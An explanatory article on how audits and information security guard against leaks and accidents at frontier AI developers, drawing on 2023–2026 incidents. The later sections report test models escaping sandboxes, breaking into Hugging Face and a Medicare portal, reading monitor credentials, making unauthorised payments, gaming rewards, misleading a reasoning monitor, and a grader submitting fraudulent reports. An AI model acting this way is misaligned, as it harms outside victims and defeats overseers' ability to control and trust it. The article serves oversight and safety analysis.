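# Audits and information security as safeguards against accidents and leaks at AI developers

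## What are audits and information security meant to prevent at an AI developer?

Audits and information security help an organisation keep control of something dangerous or valuable. An audit checks an organisation's conduct against its own rules, its public statements or an outside standard. Information security protects files and computer systems from unauthorised access. Other industries have long used both, and researchers now recommend them for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

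A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to developers of general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so a company that stops improving its models will no longer qualify. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts numbers called weights until the model performs well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

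Audits and information security are meant to prevent leaks and catastrophic accidents. In a leak, an employee, by mistake or deliberately, gives weights, code or secrets to people who were not meant to have them. If an outsider breaks in and takes them, it is called theft. In a catastrophic accident, an AI system causes severe harm that nobody at the company intended, possibly before any customer has used the system. A containment failure, in which the system acts outside the computing environment where its developers meant it to stay, can lead to such an accident.

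### Why a leak is permanent

A developer that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on computers it controls and sells access. It can refuse customers, watch for misuse, fix faults quickly or withdraw the model. This control depends on nobody else having the weights. Because weights are easy to copy, a leaked model can quickly spread beyond the developer's control, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that recovering it is then nearly impossible.

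Anyone with a copy of the model can also remove its safety measures. Some are separate from the model, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model answers, and a person running a private copy can leave them out. Others are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training (fine-tuning) can undo that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that worst-case assessments of downloadable models cover malicious fine-tuning.

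Some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish their model weights. Once they do, leaks of those weights are no longer a concern because anyone can download them. But publication is as irreversible as a leak, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what a developer does before release. Accidents during training and testing also remain possible at these companies.

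Downloadable models also limit how much a leak can add to what the public already has. According to the Singapore document, they tend to trail the best private models by only several months. In August 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, which it was about to publish, on practical know-how relevant to biological weapons, and it scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. By that estimate of the lag, a leak gives the public capabilities it would have had some months later anyway. Those months may still matter a good deal, since defenders can use them to prepare. A developer may also be holding back a model with no public counterpart, and leaked training methods could help rivals catch up.

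### Why accidents are hard to avoid

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks into four groups: malicious use, races between companies or states, AI systems that pursue their own goals, and organisational failures. Audits and information security belong mainly to the last group. Their argument about this group starts from disasters in which nobody meant harm and there was no pressure from rivals. At Chernobyl, a state-run plant, an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test in April 1986. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and at least 66 people died. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, after the space race had largely faded.

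Challenger fits the argument least well, because NASA had no competitor to beat. It did have a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the schedule reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers who wanted to wait had to prove the launch unsafe. The case shows that an organisation can put itself under pressure without a rival, but it isn't evidence that accidents happen without pressure. Frontier developers have both rivals and deadlines, so the source of the pressure may not matter much for them.

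On this argument, AI is harder to make safe than the technologies in these examples. Reactors still have accidents even though their physics is well understood and engineers stress-test the parts. Deep learning has no comparable theory. New abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and flaws can stay hidden for a long time. For example, amateurs learned to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any of them, by exploiting a previously unknown weakness. Small mistakes can also have large effects. OpenAI researchers tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of a training reward, and the model was trained overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

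Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if accidents will happen, developers should aim to stop them from growing into catastrophes. They recommend a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, outside testers who attack the system to find its weaknesses, external security audits, and several layers of defence. Security should be proportionate to what the company holds, and may eventually have to match or exceed that of the best government agencies, because the attackers may be states. They also want developers to produce positive evidence of safety before training starts, because outside testers cannot find everything the company could.

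The argument supports the danger better than it supports the remedy. The disasters show that expert organisations have accidents, and poor understanding is a reason to expect them at AI developers too. The main support for the chief risk officer and the audit team is that they are common in finance and medicine, but common practices aren't necessarily effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists third-party audits among the measures that could help society withstand AI-related shocks, but adds that there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work for AI.

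### What each safeguard does

Suppose a developer announces that only forty employees can reach the weights of its newest model and that it logs every access.

Information security is the machinery that makes the announcement true. Permissions block the forty-first employee, and alarms on the log detect someone who gets round them. An internal audit team, which sits inside the company but is independent of management, checks that this machinery works. It might compare the list of permissions with the policy, look for accounts that nobody closed when their owners left, and find out whether anyone reads the log. It reports to the board. (Many companies describe this as the third of three "lines", behind the staff who run a risk and the staff who oversee them.)

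An external audit checks what the company says about itself. Outsiders use non-public information to check whether the figure of forty is right and whether the company's practices meet a relevant standard. Without that information, they could assess only what the company chose to publish. Brundage and colleagues include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition.

Developers more often publish evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help write malicious software or whether it deceives its users. An evaluation may form part of an audit, but it would reveal nothing about the forty employees. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for measurements of organisations as well as models. They warn against judging a whole company by a test of one component, because risk also comes from hardware and from how people make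 decisions, and a model can do harm even if it never goes on sale.

Certification is narrower in another way, because it covers only what a written standard requires. An accredited body formally states, usually after an audit, that an organisation meets the standard. If the standard requires only that a developer restrict and record access to sensitive files, the developer could be certified with forty people on the access list or with four hundred.

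Only information security prevents anything directly. An audit produces findings, which lower the risk only if somebody with authority acts on them. Barkett and colleagues suggest that testers at AI developers may document a problem without having the power to change the outcome. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing also needs meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them.

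### Normal accidents and high reliability

People have long disputed whether more safeguards make a dangerous system safer. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered a valve's indicator lights, and the operators did not notice that the valve was closed. Perrow thought that extra warnings and safeguards make such systems more complex and may create new kinds of accident. The Chernobyl accident, for example, happened when a test of a new safety system went wrong.

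Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied why some organisations that run hazardous technology, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear plants, the power grid and air traffic control, have so few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises what these organisations have in common. They study every near miss and treat a quiet spell as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They employ people with different training so that an odd event gets more than one interpretation. A small group always keeps watch over the whole operation, teams practise improvising, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt the work. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot meet this standard.

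The two schools can read the same record in opposite ways. Scott Sagan's collection of near misses with nuclear weapons could show how lucky the world has been or how well the defences held. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both schools. Perrow's scheme puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems and manufacturing among the least, yet airliners rarely crash, and refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations for their good safety records, so their studies cannot show that the organisations' habits produced those records. Those organisations also had advantages that a frontier AI developer lacks: they had nearly complete knowledge of a technology that changed slowly, and safety was often their whole mission.

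Hospitals, which also lack most of them, have tried to adopt the habits anyway. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 children's healthcare organisations and found no association between an overall high-reliability score and serious harm to patients. A better score for safety culture alone was associated with less harm (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95). The study covers a small sample of organisations that answered a survey and can't establish cause, but it doesn't support the idea that adopting all the habits is enough.

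*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) tries to reconcile the schools by considering how an organization's habits change over time. Good habits contain small failures until people drift away from them, and then an unlikely event can set off the kind of accident Perrow described. On this account, a company has to keep checking whether its people still follow those habits, and an internal audit is well suited to that.

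High-reliability researchers and Perrow disagree most sharply over redundancy, the use of backups in case the first safeguard fails. The researchers admired it on aircraft carriers, where at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Perrow thought backups add complexity and tempt people into taking risks. Leveson and colleagues say each side is right about a different problem. Backups help when parts fail randomly and independently, but not against design mistakes or common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several safeguards. The space shuttle Challenger's booster joints had two rubber seals, and the failure of the primary seal led to the failure of the secondary. The second seal had also helped persuade managers that a cold-weather launch was survivable.

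Audits can slightly increase the risk of a leak at an AI developer, because each outsider who gets deep access to check the security of the model weights is one more person through whom the weights might leak.

### What another layer adds

Hendrycks and colleagues compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. How often they line up depends on whether the safeguards fail independently.

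If three safeguards each miss 1 fault in 10 and their failures are independent, all three miss the same fault 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 1 fault in 20 can defeat all three at once, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest, about 51 faults in 1,000 get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001). Nearly all of these get through because of the shared weakness, so adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce the number that get through.

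| Safeguards | Faults that defeat all of them at once | Faults that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 1 |
| Three | 1 in 20 | 51 |
| Four | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| Three | 1 in 40 | 26 |

The figures are only illustrative, but the independence of the layers matters more than their number whenever a shared weakness is much more common than all the layers happening to miss the same problem separately.

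Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the one route that passes through every layer of defence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, which an attacker's choices are not. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers layer their defences against misuse of their models, but that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

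At the developer with forty authorised employees, the alarm, the internal audit and the external audit might all depend on the same access log. Someone who can edit that log can keep the alarm from sounding and leave both sets of auditors with a false record. Deadline pressure could also weaken all three safeguards if the managers who want an early release decide which alarms to fund, how much time the audit team gets and what the external auditors may see. An external auditor who collects records directly from the machines, and whose contract those managers cannot end, removes part of this shared weakness. An external auditor who works from the company's own summary will miss most of what the other safeguards miss.

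## What leaks and accidents have AI developers had?

AI developers have leaked model weights, source code and unpublished documents. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Outsiders usually noticed the leaks first. The companies found most of the break-ins themselves, but often only when they searched old records weeks or months later.

### Leaked weights

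Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a copy for download through the message board 4chan. The leaker advertised the copy, so nobody had to detect the leak. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. Meta had screened the applicants but had no way to control what they did with the complete copies it sent them.

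In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Its answers resembled those of a model from the French developer Mistral. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old model. Mistral had watermarked the copy. Watermarks can help trace a leak but can't reverse it.

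Neither leak did the developer much visible damage. Meta let anyone download LLaMA's successor that July, and Mistral left the Miqu files online. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well developers guard weights that they keep only on their own machines.

### Files, source code and access at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them from its website. They included a draft announcement of a model that Anthropic called its most capable yet, details of a private retreat for chief executives, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Nolan reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) that the company's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff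 had apparently forgotten to do so. Anthropic removed public access after Fortune magazine told it about the files. Nolan does not report how long they had been open.

Anthropic blamed human error and said the files were early drafts with no connection to its core systems, which fairly describes most of them. But it could easily have made files private by default or occasionally checked which ones the public could open.

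Days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). Anthropic had uploaded the original code to a public software registry when it should have uploaded only the finished program. A post on X first made the leak public. No model weights leaked. The code was for the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it does, so the leak let competitors copy the harness and attackers study it.

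An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought the second leak happened because someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards were in use and failed to stop the release of half a million lines of code. Any changes the company made after the first leak did not prevent the second. Internal auditors routinely check whether old problems have stayed fixed.

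In April a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the incident. The group guessed where to find the model by using the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from the training company Mercor. They got in on the day Anthropic announced Mythos and were still using the model when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

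These people could use Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. The missing controls were tight limits on what a contractor's account could open and a check on who was using the model. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had legitimate access, which made some leak close to inevitable. He also thought China must already have breached the model, but his only argument was that a chat group had gained access.

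### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a version of a model that OpenAI sells. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

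OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier, according to a technical report from the company on 26 August. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents, which are models working through a task on their own, were reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. The team also saw an agent taking part in an improvised message board that agents had set up inside a service that many test machines shared.

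On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff investigated, traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and worked out that agents were exchanging messages through the shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Heavy use by the agents brought the shared service down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw and brought a rebuilt version online. The 27 June investigators had identified the message board, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about it or understand why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

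Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but did not know which model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

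OpenAI discovered its part in the breach only because agents were also attacking OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. Less than three hours later, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Those credentials might have let them silence the alarm, which would have been a common-cause failure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the breach began.

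Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the affair as a failure to act on warnings, and OpenAI's dates support that. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, and it may well be right that the new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, as it calculates. However, staff already had an alert two weeks before the breach and understood much of what it meant, but on 27 June they had no rule about when to stop.

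OpenAI now has a written rule that teams receiving a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so under this rule the teams would have been expected to pause the run if someone had classed the alert as severe. In the high-reliability organisations Dietterich describes, anyone can halt the work, but that would not have helped here because the people who considered a halt thought it unnecessary.

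On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the flaw that the agents had used, told the software's supplier about it, and restarted the tests, but it had not dealt with the reasons why agents kept looking for flaws. One reason was the test itself. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Checking that each exercise has a solution is an ordinary control, and it might have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

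Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned rewards for getting into off-limits parts of a system, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. So a pause in June would probably have prevented this breach, but the same models might have caused trouble elsewhere.

Most of what is known about the decisions in May and June comes from OpenAI. The two outside organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

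### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them was at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000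 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real.

None of these models had to break through a barrier to reach the internet. Each model was told in its test instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Neither company noticed for months, and the victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed either. Anthropic lists several controls that could have helped: checking every route to the internet before the tests began, which is a very ordinary precaution, watching the logs live, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards.

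The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it about seven months later while gathering records that METR had requested for an independent investigation of the incidents, before METR had examined anything. The break-in was in a set of test runs that the search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

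Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to faulty operations, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. In September it withdrew that claim, which had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, although Anthropic is cautious about how closely the simulation resembles the real world.

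Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. An auditor who relies on a company's own summary can be misled in the same way.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In that drive, Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those that partners ran. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards, and for containment it had relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly. An auditor who accepted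 the drive's scope would also have overlooked evaluations.

Anthropic also caught some problems before they did visible harm. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises as faulty, including some that were broken or that models could cheat on. Faulty exercises had stayed in use because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. People at OpenAI also overruled a correct warning in June.

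Two other organisations reported similar events that summer. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access but failed to control what it did there. According to Axios, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

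### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and found, among other things, a break-in at an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, but the company didn't tell anyone in Australia for another 29 days.

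OpenAI emailed its warning to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, so the direct harm seems to have been small. The missing controls were live monitoring of the agent and a procedure for quickly notifying a victim.

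By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving models on a page it set up after the Hugging Face breach. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The cases ranged from January to 6 October.

OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases as critical. In one, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The automated grader did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem and marked some of the answers correct. In the other, a model that was looking up public data changed live systems. In a less serious case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June and made a payment from it without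 permission. OpenAI learned of the payment in September.

In the most recent of the 19 cases, one of the models that OpenAI uses as automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. OpenAI now monitors all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models receive rewards. If the monitors are AI models, they can fail in some of the same ways as the models they monitor.

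### What the record leaves out

The public record contains only incidents that somebody detected and disclosed. Apart from what incident-reporting laws require, developers largely decide for themselves what to publish. In one case, a group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant wiki for German software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had considered the case similar to others it had already described, and that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

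Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports.

Anthropic's record is also incomplete. The American congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked the company how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside the environments they were authorised to use. On 2 September he complained that its reply did not address the question.

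For these reasons, the counts are not a sound basis for ranking companies. A developer that searches millions of old records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. The cluster of OpenAI cases in May and June may mean that its models behaved unusually badly then, but it could also reflect where the company looked hardest. Totals also depend on definitions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an outside catalogue, covers any AI agent that clearly acted against its user's intentions, so it listed 44 cases by June 2026, before most of OpenAI's had come to light.

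Thefts of model weights are probably the hardest cases to count. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became public because somebody posted the files. A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never notice it.

### Which controls were missing

Because faults are easier to see in hindsight, the table below counts a fault as one an audit could have found only if an auditor with ordinary methods, and no knowledge of what was about to happen, would have had a good reason to look in the right place. By that test, an audit could have found several of the conditions that allowed these incidents, such as an open connection or a missing stop rule, but it could not have predicted the incidents themselves.

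The OpenAI case is the hardest to judge. An auditor probably would not have found the unknown software flaws, but could have asked who had the authority to stop a test, on what grounds, and whether a warning from one team would reach the people in charge of the response. These are standard questions in a review of any emergency plan.

| Missing control | Case | Who noticed, and when | Could an audit have caught it beforehand? |
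|---|---|---|---|
| Control over copies sent to outsiders | LLaMA (2023) and Miqu (2024) weights | The public, once someone had posted the files | Only in part. It could have warned that nobody can recall a copy |
| Private by default | Anthropic's unpublished files (March 2026) | Fortune; length of exposure not reported | Yes, by listing what a stranger could open |
| Check of a software package before release | Claude Code source code (March 2026) | Someone posting on X | Yes, especially after the similar leak of February 2025 |
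| Limits on contractors' access | Unauthorised use of Mythos (April 2026) | Bloomberg, while the use was still going on | Probably, if the audit covered suppliers |
| Test that the environment is sealed | Anthropic's four containment failures (January 2026 onwards) | Anthropic, up to about seven months later | Yes, if the audit covered partners' test environments |
| Rule for stopping a test, and a route for warnings to reach leaders | OpenAI and Hugging Face (July 2026) | Hugging Face detected the breach; OpenAI recognised its own part nine days after it began | In part: the weak response plan, but not the unknown software flaws |
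| Live monitoring of training and evaluation runs | Medicare portal and cryptocurrency wallet (June 2026) | OpenAI, about two to three months later | Yes for the lack of monitoring, no for the particular break-ins |

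## What does an internal audit check, and does having one help?

Internal auditors check whether a company has the controls it needs and whether its staff use them. They look for faults such as an open internet connection in a test environment or a missing rule about when to stop a test. In corporate governance, "internal audit" has a narrow meaning. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term only for an independent team that evaluates the company's risk management, so it does not cover a safety researcher who tests a colleague's model.

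### The three lines model

The three lines model divides responsibility for risk so that people don't have to judge their own work. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. According to Schuett, most listed companies use it, and it is especially popular in finance.

The first line is the staff whose work creates the risk. At an AI developer, these include the engineers who train models and run the computers that hold the weights. The second line is the specialists who advise those engineers, watch the risks and challenge decisions. Internal audit is the third line and checks the other two. For example, if an engineer asks for access to the weights, a manager approves or refuses the request under rules that a security team wrote, and the security team watches for exceptions. Internal auditors later check whether managers follow the rules and whether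 the security team notices when they don't.

The head of internal audit reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, a small group of directors that oversees the accounts and the auditors. The board, not the chief executive, should approve the team's budget and decide whether its head keeps the job. Auditors should be able to see any record or system and question any employee. They must not design the controls they check, because an auditor who wrote the access rules would have a reason to find them adequate. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that engineers who move into the audit team have the same conflict of interest over controls they helped to build, and suggest a cooling-off period before these engineers audit those controls.

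These arrangements exist because directors know less about the company than executives do. Most directors work part-time and get their information from the people they are supposed to supervise. A chief risk officer tells them how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit assesses how reliable that account is.

### Schuett's case for frontier developers

AI developers can't measure their risks well, so Schuett argues that somebody should check how they measure them. A developer may never test for a dangerous ability, or may test for it in a laboratory setting that predicts little about real use. The people who interpret the results often built the model and want to release it. A sufficiently capable model might also behave differently during tests. Auditors could question how the company chose its tests, compare them with those of other developers, and sit in on staff meetings about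 the results. For example, they might have challenged Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 break-ins, which relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Some frameworks have included promises to pause work if the safeguards are too weak for the model. A pause would be very expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people had really assessed the safeguards or had only completed the paperwork.

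Schuett illustrates the board's need for information with OpenAI's November 2023 crisis, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. After an outcry, directors who had dismissed him had to resign. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether an internal audit team would have changed anything. He also suggests that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, although this is not typically their job. Whistleblowers could then raise a concern outside their chain of command without sending dangerous information outside the company.

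He concedes that audits slow people down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He would have welcomed that delay, but a company racing its rivals may not. Executives can also informally influence auditors who are formally independent. The benefits also depend on who is on the audit team, and very few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

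The argument gives good reasons to expect a benefit, but it is not based on results from AI developers, because none of them seemed to have an internal audit team at the time. Auditors also had no established method for frontier AI. Financial auditors can check accounts against detailed accounting rules, but an auditor of dangerous-capability tests has to decide what makes a good test, and may have to decide again for the next model.

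### What the team would look at, and who would be in it

Because no team can check everything, Gomez and colleagues describe how auditors choose what to examine. They rank the company's risks by likelihood and impact, trace the steps by which each could lead to harm, and identify the controls at those steps. They then submit their plan to the board for approval. In the paper's made-up risk register, theft of model weights by a state shares the top score with catastrophic cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction.

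They sort possible audits by whether the auditors examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions.

| What auditors examine | Example of a question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its filters still block dangerous answers when a skilled attacker tries to get round them? | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Can a machine in a sealed test environment reach the internet? | More slowly | Medium |
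| Decisions | Who may stop a test, and do warnings reach that person? | Slowest | Low |

Each kind of audit leaves some risks unchecked. Auditing the model does nothing to protect its weights from theft, and an audit of the systems can't establish how dangerous the model is. Audits of decision-making are cheap because they consist mostly of interviews and documents, but they can miss what happens on the machines. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but attackers still got in through a known flaw it had not fixed.

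The leaks and break-ins at AI developers suggest that internal audits should start with systems and decisions. An auditor with no special knowledge of machine learning could have checked there for most of the missing controls. Testing the models again would probably add less, since developers already pay outside specialists to do that.

A company can employ its own auditors, outsource the whole job to another firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the systems and can keep sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and has seen how other companies work. However, the company has to let sensitive files leave its control, and the firm may also hope to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists for particular audits. Companies can also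 change their approach as they grow. The British bank Monzo, for example, went from a fully outsourced team in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

In a mixed team, each side may assume the other has checked something. A misunderstanding of this sort between Anthropic and its test supplier Irregular left an internet connection open for months. The head of the audit team would need to write down who tests what and who makes sure management acts on each finding.

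How much access to give auditors is harder to settle, because internal auditors normally expect to see everything and developers want to limit who can see the model weights. With only policies and organisation charts, auditors can confirm what the company intends. With interviews and incident records, they can check whether staff follow the policies, and with logs and system settings, they can test the systems directly. When a company withholds evidence, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state openly that they can give only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance".

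Several precautions reduce the danger. General auditors can read policies and minutes on ordinary company computers, while a few technical auditors examine the sensitive material in a clean room. This is a closed computing environment that has no internet connection, prevents text from being copied out and records everything the auditors do. Access can also expire after a set period or allow only a limited number of queries. Most security audits don't require anyone to open the weights, because the auditor only needs to know who can reach the file.

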